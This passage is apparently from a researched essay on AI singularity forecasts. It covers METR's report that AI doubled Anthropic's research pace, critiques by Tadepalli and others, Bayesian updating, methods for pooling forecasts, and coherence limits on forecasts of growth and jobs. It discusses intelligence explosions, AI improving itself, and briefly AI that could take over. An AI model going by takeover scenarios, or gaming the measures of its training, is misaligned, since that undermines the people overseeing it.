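If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, Cotra reasons, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, and AI was speeding up only the software, so software progress has to go roughly two to three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need experiments, which AI doesn't make cheaper in her simple model. If labour and experiments matter equally, a given software speed-up requires the square of that speed-up in labour, which is 4 to 9 times. Good ideas then run out sooner, so the labour multiple has to keep rising to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of it for autumn 2026 is 10.

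This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal emoji polls, they put the speed-up of their own work at 12 times by October. However, people are poor judges of this. In METR's study of early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also recommended that the company use a larger sample and different framing in its staff surveys.

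The economist Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, and changed his mind within weeks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that such large speed-ups have consequences that nobody would accept. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

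If AI made every researcher 7 times as fast, progress would be 2.9 times as fast (7^0.55). Anthropic would have to lose 91% of its experimental computing power to cancel that gain. By a similar calculation, it would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The figure for Anthropic could well be higher, because OpenAI is a different company and its question compared the newest AI with an older one rather than with no AI. Tadepalli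 expects that it was higher, but only slightly.

His alternative explanation is faster growth in computing power for experiments. METR excluded faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power to test ideas. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as its past trend implied, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) concludes that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

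The figures he offers, 1.24 and 1.12, multiply to about 1.4, which is less than a doubling. Either AI helped more than OpenAI's survey suggests, or computing power for experiments more than doubled relative to its trend, or progress has not really doubled. The last possibility is serious because METR also obtained 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic could resolve much of this dispute by publishing how its computing power for experiments has grown.

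AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models first appeared in late 2024, so they can't easily explain why Anthropic's pace rose after October 2025, but they show that a new training method can cause a speedup that people might otherwise credit to automated research.

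Evidence from Google DeepMind also counts against raising the estimate. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Tadepalli thinks DeepMind's results resemble OpenAI's more than METR's picture of Anthropic. He adds that DeepMind's newest models have closed much of the public gap with its rivals, which would be odd if automated research were now the most important factor.

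DeepMind's account has since become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

Suppose the forecaster thinks DeepMind's October report is half as likely if full automation is close as if it is not. Her odds of 10 to 4 become 5 to 4, and her probability falls from 71% to 56%. A ratio much lower than a half would be hard to justify, since one company can automate its research while another lags behind.

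### Sooner, or more explosive?

The forecaster at the end of the last section gave separate probabilities for full automation and for a singularity after it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards earlier automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. The first update seems clear to him because AI is already speeding up research more, and improving faster, than he expected, so less progress is needed to reach full automation.

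For the second, he asks whether AI's improvement of itself can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. He divides the loop into three links:

- *Better models supply more research labour.* This link looks much stronger than he thought. Labour seems to have grown a great deal while the capabilities index rose by only about two years' worth of progress.
- *More labour adds to the total research effort.* This link looks slightly stronger. If extra labour barely helped without more chips, AI could hardly have doubled the pace. But the evidence doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.
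- *More effort produces better models.* This link looks a bit stronger, because some of the recent progress seems to have come more easily than before.

Davidson observes that doubting one link means trusting another more. For example, someone who denies that AI supplied much extra labour still has to explain the faster progress, perhaps by saying that each unit of effort now achieves more. This does not apply if other inputs rose, such as hiring or computing power for experiments. Tadepalli explains the faster progress this way, and if that is right, the report contains little evidence that progress would accelerate with a fixed stock of chips.

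The earlier forecaster estimated a 60% chance of full automation in time, a 44.4% chance of a singularity if it happened and a 5% chance if it didn't, which came to 29%. Suppose METR's report leads her to raise the first figure to 80% and the second to 50%. Her total rises to 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 41%. Raising only the first figure would have brought it to 37%, and raising only the second would have brought it to 32%.

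Tadepalli also distinguishes automating AI research from reaching superintelligence. People who expect a long gap between the two usually think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research. He argues that METR's report should not change their minds about the gap, because METR studied only AI research. For example, two forecasters might both raise their probability of SAR by some date from 20% to 71%. If one gives a 70% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would follow within a few months, that forecaster's probability of both happening on that schedule rises from 14% to 50%. If the other gives a 20% chance, the increase is only from 4% to 14%.

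### Why expected updates cancel out

Before METR published, the forecaster who started at 20% could have worked out how she would respond to each result. If she trusted the method, she gave a 14% chance to a finding that the pace had doubled, which would take her to 71%. She gave an 86% chance to no such finding, which would take her down to about 12%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely they were, is

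0.14 × 71.4% + 0.86 × 11.6% = 20%

By the law of total probability, a forecaster's prior must equal the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She can expect a small fall to be more likely than a large rise, but she can't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. If she is sure that next year's evidence will make her more confident of a singularity, she already has a reason to be more confident now.

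The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. The table covers several milestones because the group has changed which ones it forecasts. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using the AI for software engineering.

| Date | Main evidence or method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The *AI 2027* scenario | Full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027 |
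| Around the end of 2025 | First version of the AI Futures Model | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder: late 2029 |
| February 2026 | Progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace | The scenario's 2027 events fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, if that pace continues |
| April 2026 | New models and a faster trend in coding | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Speed-up of coders, and company revenue | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives SAR a 50% chance before 2029 |
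| November 2026 | METR's report | SAR probably in 2027 |

The February figures come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the 65% to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. The forecasters had been extending METR's trend in *time horizons*, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by one new model, Opus 4.6, and cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

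By August the group wanted methods that relied less on this trend, because people disagree about what horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added one based on how much AI speeds up coders. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up factor, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and projects the result forward using the rate at which it doubles.

All three updates between April and November 2026 moved the dates earlier. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this run doesn't show incoherence. A much longer run would suggest that the group was too slow to react to each piece of evidence.

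Tadepalli calls people's reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". One way to test for this is to ask how the opposite finding would have changed their estimates. Someone who went from 20% to 71% because METR found a doubling should have been ready to drop from 20% to 12% if it had found none. DeepMind's report of steady progress, a month earlier, was weaker evidence against a doubling, so it should have lowered their estimate at least a little.

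## What do forecasters say now, and why do they disagree?

METR published its report on 5 November 2026, and several well-known forecasters gave new estimates over the next three weeks. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had just changed his own mind; in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He then hosted Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed several of the new estimates and added his own in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

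Two larger groups had made forecasts before the report came out. About 1,800 people on the forecasting website Metaculus have predicted when someone will announce the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records.

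| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 16 November | Superintelligence within a year, if developers do not slow down | About 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | An intelligence explosion within about three years that makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% |
| Erdil | 27 November | The same | 10% to 20% |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
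| Patel | 13 November | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Ord | July | Transformative AI, by his own threshold of AI that could take over and at least doubles the pace of science | Median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Metaculus | February | First general AI system announced | April 2033 |
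| LEAP experts | April to May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

Mowshowitz's figure is a little lower than the AI Futures Project's, which expects SAR in 2027. Apart from the two LEAP groups, only Kokotajlo and Erdil gave probabilities for the same event.

### Different events and conditions

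Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by "timelines", including the time until an AI system has a particular ability, until AI takes over AI research, until AI has some effect on the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart.

LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Forecasters predict when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

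The median of 2050 applies only if that agreement comes before 2100. The experts gave this an 80% chance, so their overall probability is roughly 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, by 2050, and it passes 50% only in the late 2050s. Their 25% for 2039 likewise becomes 20%. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two separate questions.

On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. That is well above the 20% for AGI by 2039, so many of them apparently think AI could transform the world without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

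Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do all tasks, and 2116 for machines that can fully automate all occupations. The two dates seem hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks.

Some forecasts are also conditional. Christiano's one in three assumes that developers do not slow down. Suppose someone accepts that figure but sees a 25% chance of a major slowdown, which would reduce the chance of superintelligence within a year to 5%. Their overall probability is 0.75 × 0.333 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 26%. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore reach different totals if they disagree about what governments and companies will do.

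### Different priors

Davidson's estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 ranged from 1.3% to 18% before he considered any progress in AI. If two people started from the low and high ends of that range, and agreed that everything since then was ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not, their estimates would now be 12% and 69%.

Erdil and Kokotajlo are closer than that. Moving from 10% or 20% to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of between 4 and 9. A single strong report could provide that much evidence to someone who trusted it. Patel notes that the two men did not think their probabilities were very far apart. Erdil accepts that a software explosion could happen, meaning a loop that runs for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out and may deliver ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence so far is too weak to justify high confidence in something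 so extreme.

Others start from how earlier warnings turned out. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic have thousands of AI agents doing useful work, but notes in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that the main risks raised in the loud safety debates of 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. It is reasonable to judge new warnings of harm by that record, but it is a weaker guide to how fast AI research will go, because a forecast of harm can fail even when the forecast of AI's abilities behind it was right.

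### Different readings of the same evidence

AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel more than almost anything else. In 2023 AI systems could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects similar progress in AI research, which also has many problems with checkable answers where persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help. He thinks these strengths matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so resolving conjectures is only part of their job. AI companies mainly want methods that make training more efficient or models more capable, and they can use such methods without understanding why they work.

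Ord interprets the same results differently. He sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, and he suspects that AI research sometimes depends on rare ideas of that kind. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

Forecasters disagree mainly about how much of past AI progress came from *hill-climbing*, making many small changes and keeping those that improve a score. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did. If the necessary ideas were already available, a persistent search might have found it. But this is weak evidence, because it is a single case chosen afterwards and inventions seem more obvious in hindsight.

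A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that someone has to define a score before anyone can improve it, and that turning vague aims into measures that AI can't cheat is most of the work of building AGI. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

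In his own study, he also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text, both of which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field. This supports his view that AI could automate much of that progress. It does not help much with skills that nobody can score automatically.

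Ord thinks those skills are the main reason for doubt. AI systems learn mathematics from their own attempts, and a system that learned to run a café profitably in the same way might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He also points out that AI keeps mastering tests that were once hard, but that nobody knows whether one or ten more layers of ability remain after the current one.

### Does faster AI research change the rest of the economy?

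Even forecasters who agree on when AI will automate AI research can disagree about what follows. Patel concedes that today's systems are worse than people at almost everything and that they learn poorly on the job, which limits their usefulness. He expects automated research to fix this, because improvements in learning methods tend to apply to many tasks. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images. He imagines a year with as much progress as the step from GPT-3, a model from 2020, to GPT-6.

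Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, with more raw ability than anyone else but little practical experience. Senior jobs may require having lived through events that happen once a decade. Many copies of an AI system can pool their experience, but they still have to wait for those events to happen. He thinks a superintelligence might become competent at some senior jobs in six months but could take as long as 20 years to learn others. If most jobs took closer to six months, the result could be a singularity. If most took closer to 20 years, AI might still be transformative, but the change would be too slow to count as a singularity.

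Christiano disagrees and, according to Patel, thinks a system trained entirely in a data centre could still leave people with very little chance of competing with it. Nobody has tested either position because no such system exists.

### Should a forecast cover a wide range of dates?

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that well-informed people have disagreed for years. A forecaster who gives a narrow range of dates must think that those who disagree are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, although among equals they would do so about half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their arguments.

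The second reason is that individual experts are less sure than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote his essay in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI at least as good as top experts. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to a date after 2050.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from the experts' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. A typical expert who widened a forecast to take in everyone else's would therefore roughly double its variance. That raises the standard deviation by a factor of √2, making the range about 40% wider, but the forecast would still contain plenty of information.

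A commenter on Ord's essay gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The commenter saw good but not clear-cut arguments for this view, and said that deferring to other experts would barely lengthen the estimate. This position can be reasonable, because Ord's first reason applies to equals who have considered the same evidence. Someone who has found a specific mistake in an opposing argument, or has seen new data, need not give the other side equal weight. The LEAP experts, for example, answered six months before METR's report.

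However, nearly all forecasters find their own arguments convincing, even when they disagree with each other. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about four months, and by November he thought superhuman AI was more likely than not within about three years. When estimates move this fast, a narrow range is likely to be wrong. A broad distribution is therefore the better default for anyone who can't point to particular evidence that others have missed.

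Forecasts that spread the arrival date over many years still include a substantial chance of early arrival. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so he estimates that a five-year project, such as writing an influential book, keeps about 80% of its expected value.

### Combining two forecasts

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a singularity by some date at 2% and another puts it at 90%. The simplest way to combine the forecasts is to average the probabilities, which gives 46%.

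Another way is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so the result is

√(1/49 × 9) = 3/7

Odds of 3 to 7 equal a probability of 30%. This is lower than 46% because the sceptic's odds of 49 to 1 against are more extreme than the other forecaster's 9 to 1 in favour.

Averaging probabilities suits someone who thinks that one of the two forecasters has the right model of the world but can't tell which. Each then has a half chance of being right, and the law of total probability gives 46%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds treats the two forecasts as estimates from the same evidence, with errors in opposite directions. This method gives much more influence to anyone who is nearly certain. If the sceptic said 0.4% instead of 2%, the average probability would hardly change,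 at 45%, but the probability from the geometric mean would fall to 16%. If any forecaster said exactly zero, it would be zero, whatever the others thought.

The methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both forecasters see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises their estimates to 9% and 98%. The geometric mean of their new odds gives 68%, the same as applying the ratio to the earlier 30%. Averaging their new probabilities gives 54%, but applying the ratio to the earlier average of 46% gives 81%. These results differ because the evidence also bears on which forecaster is right. The second thought the evidence more likely, so she should now get more than half the weight. Adjusting the weights by Bayes' rule raises the average to 81%.

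The choice of method matters less when estimates are closer together. Erdil's 15% and Kokotajlo's 55% average to 35%, and the geometric method gives 32%.

Neither method gives the right answer when forecasters have separate information. Suppose two people both start at 20% and end at 50%, so each has seen evidence that multiplied their odds by 4. If they read the same report, the combined estimate should stay at 50%. If their evidence is independent, the odds should be multiplied by 16, which turns the starting odds of 1 to 4 into 4 to 1, or 80%. Both kinds of average give 50% in either case. Anyone pooling forecasts therefore has to find out how the forecasters reached them.

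Panels such as LEAP often report the median, which is unaffected by how extreme the other answers are. If five people say 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%, the median is 10%, the average is 33%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 22%.

A pooled forecast also depends on whose forecasts go into it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs scored only 0.26 points below the professionals, while a team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below them. A large crowd can therefore do worse than a small, well-chosen group. But choosing such a group requires past results on similar questions, and nobody has a record of forecasting singularities.

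### When forecasters rely on each other

Many of the November estimates depend on the same evidence. The AI Futures Project based its new dates on METR's report, and Patel lists it first among his evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, for working with him on much of his essay. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as another response to METR. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines when he heard Christiano's interview. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) writes that the interview adds "further fuel" to this process, and that Christiano's standing in the field gives his words considerable weight.

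A forecaster who puts the probability of a singularity at 20% might hear four respected people say that they now expect one sooner. If she treats each statement as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 81 and her estimate rises to 95%. If all four are reacting to one report with a likelihood ratio of 3, her estimate should rise only to about 43%. Their agreement can justify a slightly higher estimate, because four competent readers might have spotted a serious flaw in the report and did not.

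Any weakness in the shared source affects every forecast that relies on it. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) notes in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that Anthropic was about to go public when METR published, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to accelerate. A shared social setting can have a similar effect. Lambert thinks the competitive culture of the leading companies and of San Francisco amplifies any worry about AI. Sceptics can also copy each other, and several who rely on the same argument about past growth should count for little more than one.

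A good record is a reason to defer to a forecaster, but only on similar questions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people predicted AI's technical progress very well, largely by taking the trends on graphs seriously, but did much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. A singularity involves both technical and social change, so their record supports their forecasts of automated research more than their forecasts of a transformed world. Success in other fields is even harder to interpret. The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptical essay, credits Ramez Naam with foreseeing the solar and battery revolutions long before most people did. That is impressive, but those forecasts did not require judging how fast a technology could improve itself, as forecasts of an intelligence explosion do.

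The commenter who defended a narrower range usually publishes an estimate that leaves out most deference to others. This is a partial remedy for what the commenter calls "deference cascades", in which people adopt one another's numbers and then count them as agreement. The commenter's private estimate includes that deference, which makes it slightly broader and its median later. The published estimate is more useful to anyone pooling forecasts, but the private one is the better basis for decisions.

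## If a singularity is likely, what else must be likely?

The probability a forecaster assigns to a singularity (S) limits what she can consistently forecast about growth, jobs or politics. The limits come from the law of total probability, by which the probability of an outcome Y is the chance that Y happens with a singularity plus the chance that Y happens without one.

### Lower and upper limits

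If a singularity (S) guarantees some outcome (Y), then P(Y) must be at least P(S). For example, a singularity by 2035 would by definition include a great acceleration in technological progress by then. Someone who gives the singularity a 60% chance must therefore give that acceleration at least 60%, and may give it more, since progress could accelerate without transforming the world.

Most outcomes are merely probable given S. If P(S) is 0.6 and P(Y given S) is 0.8, then 60 of 100 possible futures contain a singularity, and 48 of those 60 also contain Y. P(Y) is therefore at least 0.48, and it is 0.88 if Y also happens in all 40 other futures.

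The table keeps P(Y given S) at 0.8 and changes P(S).

| P(S) | Lowest P(Y) | Highest P(Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 98% |
| 30% | 24% | 94% |
| 60% | 48% | 88% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% |

The gap between the limits always equals the chance that there is no singularity, so P(S) can constrain the probability of Y a lot when it is high but hardly at all when it is low.

A forecast inside the limits may still be hard to defend. If P(S) is 0.6 and P(Y given S) is 0.8, futures with a singularity contribute 0.48 to P(Y). A forecaster who puts P(Y) at 0.50 therefore has only 0.02 left for futures without one. Those futures have a total probability of 0.40, so her forecast implies a 5% chance of Y in them. If Y might well happen anyway, as a large rise in electricity prices might, 5% is probably too low.

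### Working backwards to P(S)

By the same arithmetic, a forecast of Y limits P(S). Suppose someone gives a sharp rise in unemployment by 2035 a 20% chance overall, and an 80% chance if a singularity happens by then. The rise then occurs in 20 of their 100 futures. If 25 of those futures contained a singularity, 80% of the 25 would account for all 20 rises, so their P(S) can't exceed 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

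Forecasts that life will go on as usual also limit the probability a person can consistently give to a singularity. For example, someone might be 95% sure that most adults will still have paid work in 2035, but only 50% sure if a singularity happens before then. He then gives a 5% chance to most adults not having paid work, and half of his probability of a singularity must fall within that 5%. His probability of a singularity by 2035 can therefore be at most 10%.

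People whose forecasts break these limits must change at least one of their estimates, but the rules don't determine which. The man who forecasts unemployment at 20% and a singularity at 60% could lower P(S), raise his unemployment forecast to at least 48%, or decide that a singularity would cause less unemployment than he thought.

### Why coherence matters

An incoherent forecaster will accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose her money. Suppose she gives S 60%, Y given S 80%, and Y only 30%. By her own figures, a ticket that pays $1 if both S and Y happen is worth 48 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if Y happens is worth 30 cents. A trader sells her the first ticket and buys the second from her at those prices, gaining 18 cents. If he has to pay her a dollar, Y has happened, so she owes him a dollar too. He therefore keeps at least 18 cents whatever happens.

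This kind of guaranteed profit can measure incoherence. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used it in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) to test AI forecasting programs on sets of logically related questions. No forecaster is perfectly consistent, so they counted a failure only when the error was at least as bad as giving the two main parties in a US presidential election a combined 110% chance of winning. More consistent programs tended to be more accurate. For some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9.

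Paleka and colleagues tried to correct these inconsistencies with a program that adjusted its forecasts until they agreed with each other. The program improved on the checks it had adjusted for, but it did no better on other checks and its forecasts were no more accurate. Testing for coherence can therefore expose a bad set of forecasts but can't show that a set is good, because coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong.

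### Means, medians and hidden upheaval

Growth can take many values, so a single probability is not enough to forecast it. Suppose a forecaster expects the economy to grow by 2% a year without a singularity and 15% a year with one. If her probability of a singularity, P(S), is 0.4, her mean forecast is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 15%, or 7.2%. If P(S) is 0.6, her mean forecast is 9.8%.

Her median, the growth rate she thinks is as likely to be exceeded as not, behaves differently. In the next table, growth follows a bell curve in each case, one with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the other with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The last column gives the growth rate she thinks has a 10% chance of being exceeded.

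| P(S) | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 15.0% |
| 40% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| 49% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 17.5% |
| 51% | 8.6% | 8.8% | 17.6% |
| 60% | 9.8% | 12.1% | 17.9% |

The median rises by less than one percentage point as P(S) goes from 10% to 40%, but it more than doubles as P(S) goes from 49% to 51%. A forecast can therefore have an unremarkable median even when it gives a singularity a large chance. Two forecasters with medians of 2.1% and 3.0% seem to agree, although one thinks a singularity is four times as likely as the other does.

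The mean shows the difference between the two forecasts, but neither forecaster expects growth near the mean. At a P(S) of 0.4, the mean is 7.2%, and growth near that rate is very unlikely. The mean growth rate also understates the mean size of the future economy, because growth compounds. After ten years, the economy is 1.2 times as large at 2% growth and 4.0 times as large at 15%. With P(S) at 0.4, the average is 2.35 times, which would take steady growth of 8.9% a year.

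We can therefore learn what a forecaster thinks about a singularity by asking for her 90th percentile for growth, or for the chance that growth exceeds some high figure such as 10%. The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found a median growth forecast of 2.5% a year among economists, AI company staff and several other groups. The section "Do economic forecasts and market prices agree with high estimates?" examines what probability of a singularity is compatible with that median.

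### From invention to widespread use

If B can't happen before A, the probability that B has happened by any given date is at most the probability that A has. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2034 can't give a higher chance by that date to anything that requires AGI. Most consequences also take time to arrive, and forecasters often forget to add this delay.

Readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued about such a delay in June 2026. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. One reader replied that knowledge-work employment should then have a 25% chance of collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered a bet in which Alexander would win $3,000 or lose $1,000.

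Other commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Alexander had allowed separately for a *diffusion gap*, the time from AI that could do 90% of those jobs to AI that actually does half of them. The gap exists because companies sign multi-year contracts, regulators object, and firing people is unpleasant. Alexander put the chance of a gap under three years at 25%, and under ten years at 50%. One commenter multiplied 25% by 25% and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI would do half of all knowledge work by 2030. At those odds, a bet at 3 to 1 would lose Alexander $750 on average, even with a deadline of 2030 instead of 2027.

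The 1 in 16 is a better answer than 25%, but it leaves out other routes to the same result, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a gap of two years. If the dates and gaps are spread evenly between Alexander's figures, those routes raise the total to about 8%. The multiplication also assumes that an early AGI and a short gap are independent. If two events each have a 25% chance, the chance of both happening can be anywhere from 0% to 25%, depending on how they are related. Alexander suggests one reason they might be connected, which is that capable AI could organise its own adoption by doing the work of the IT department that a company would otherwise have to hire.

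AI could do much of today's work without employment collapsing. A commenter noted that AI was already writing more than 90% of code while the market for programmers had barely changed. Another argued that if AI did 90% of today's tasks, the remaining 10% might become so valuable that companies hired more people to do them. The reader who proposed the bet had treated AI being able to do the work, AI actually doing it, and people losing their jobs as a single event.

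### Medians don't add or subtract

Adding Alexander's median gap of ten years to his median date for AGI gives 2044 as a rough estimate of when AI will do half of knowledge work. The estimate is only rough because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians.

The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* describes a case in which this may have misled someone. Forecasters on Metaculus expected a weak form of general AI in April 2026 and a stronger form in January 2031, about 57 months later. Asked directly how long the gap would be, they said about 26 months. A commenter replied that even one perfectly consistent person could give such answers. For example, someone might consider three futures equally likely:

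| Future | Weak AI | Strong AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 2035 | 8 years |
| 2 | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years |
| 3 | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median dates, 2030 and 2035, are five years apart, but the median gap is two years. The Metaculus answers may still have been inconsistent, because different people could have answered each question and some may not have updated their forecasts.

Alexander draws a similar conclusion from two medians. He expects AI to surpass the top human geniuses in 90% of fields a median of four years after AGI. Because this is shorter than his median diffusion gap of ten years, he concludes that "in most timelines" superhuman AI arrives before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. This does not follow from the medians alone. Here are four equally likely futures that match every figure he gives for the two gaps:

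| Future | Years from AGI to superhuman AI | Years from AGI to widespread use | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 | Superhuman AI |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1 | Widespread use |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | Widespread use |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | Widespread use |

Superhuman AI comes first in only one of the four. If the two gaps are independent, it comes first about 65% of the time, so Alexander may well be right. But his conclusion depends on how the gaps are related, which can't be inferred from the medians.

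### Outcomes that share a cause

A singularity would affect many things at once, so forecasts of them depend on each other. Suppose P(S) is 0.5, and consider five outcomes, such as very fast growth, a cure for a major disease and a hundredfold rise in the number of robots. If each has an 80% chance with a singularity and a 10% chance without one, each has a 45% chance overall. Someone who treats the outcomes as independent will multiply these figures and greatly underestimate the chance that all five happen, and the chance that none do.

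| | Treated as independent | With S as a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All five happen | 2% | 16% |
| None happens | 5% | 30% |

The second column assumes that S is the only connection between the five events. The correct method is to multiply the probabilities within each kind of future and then average the results. The chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or 33%, with a singularity and practically zero without one, so the overall chance is half of 33%, or about 16%.

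Because these outcomes share a cause, each is evidence for the others. If the cure arrives, the probability of a singularity rises from 50% to 89%, and that of very fast growth from 45% to 72%. A planner who treats each change as an independent 45% risk will underestimate the chance that they all happen.

### What accompanies a singularity and what it causes

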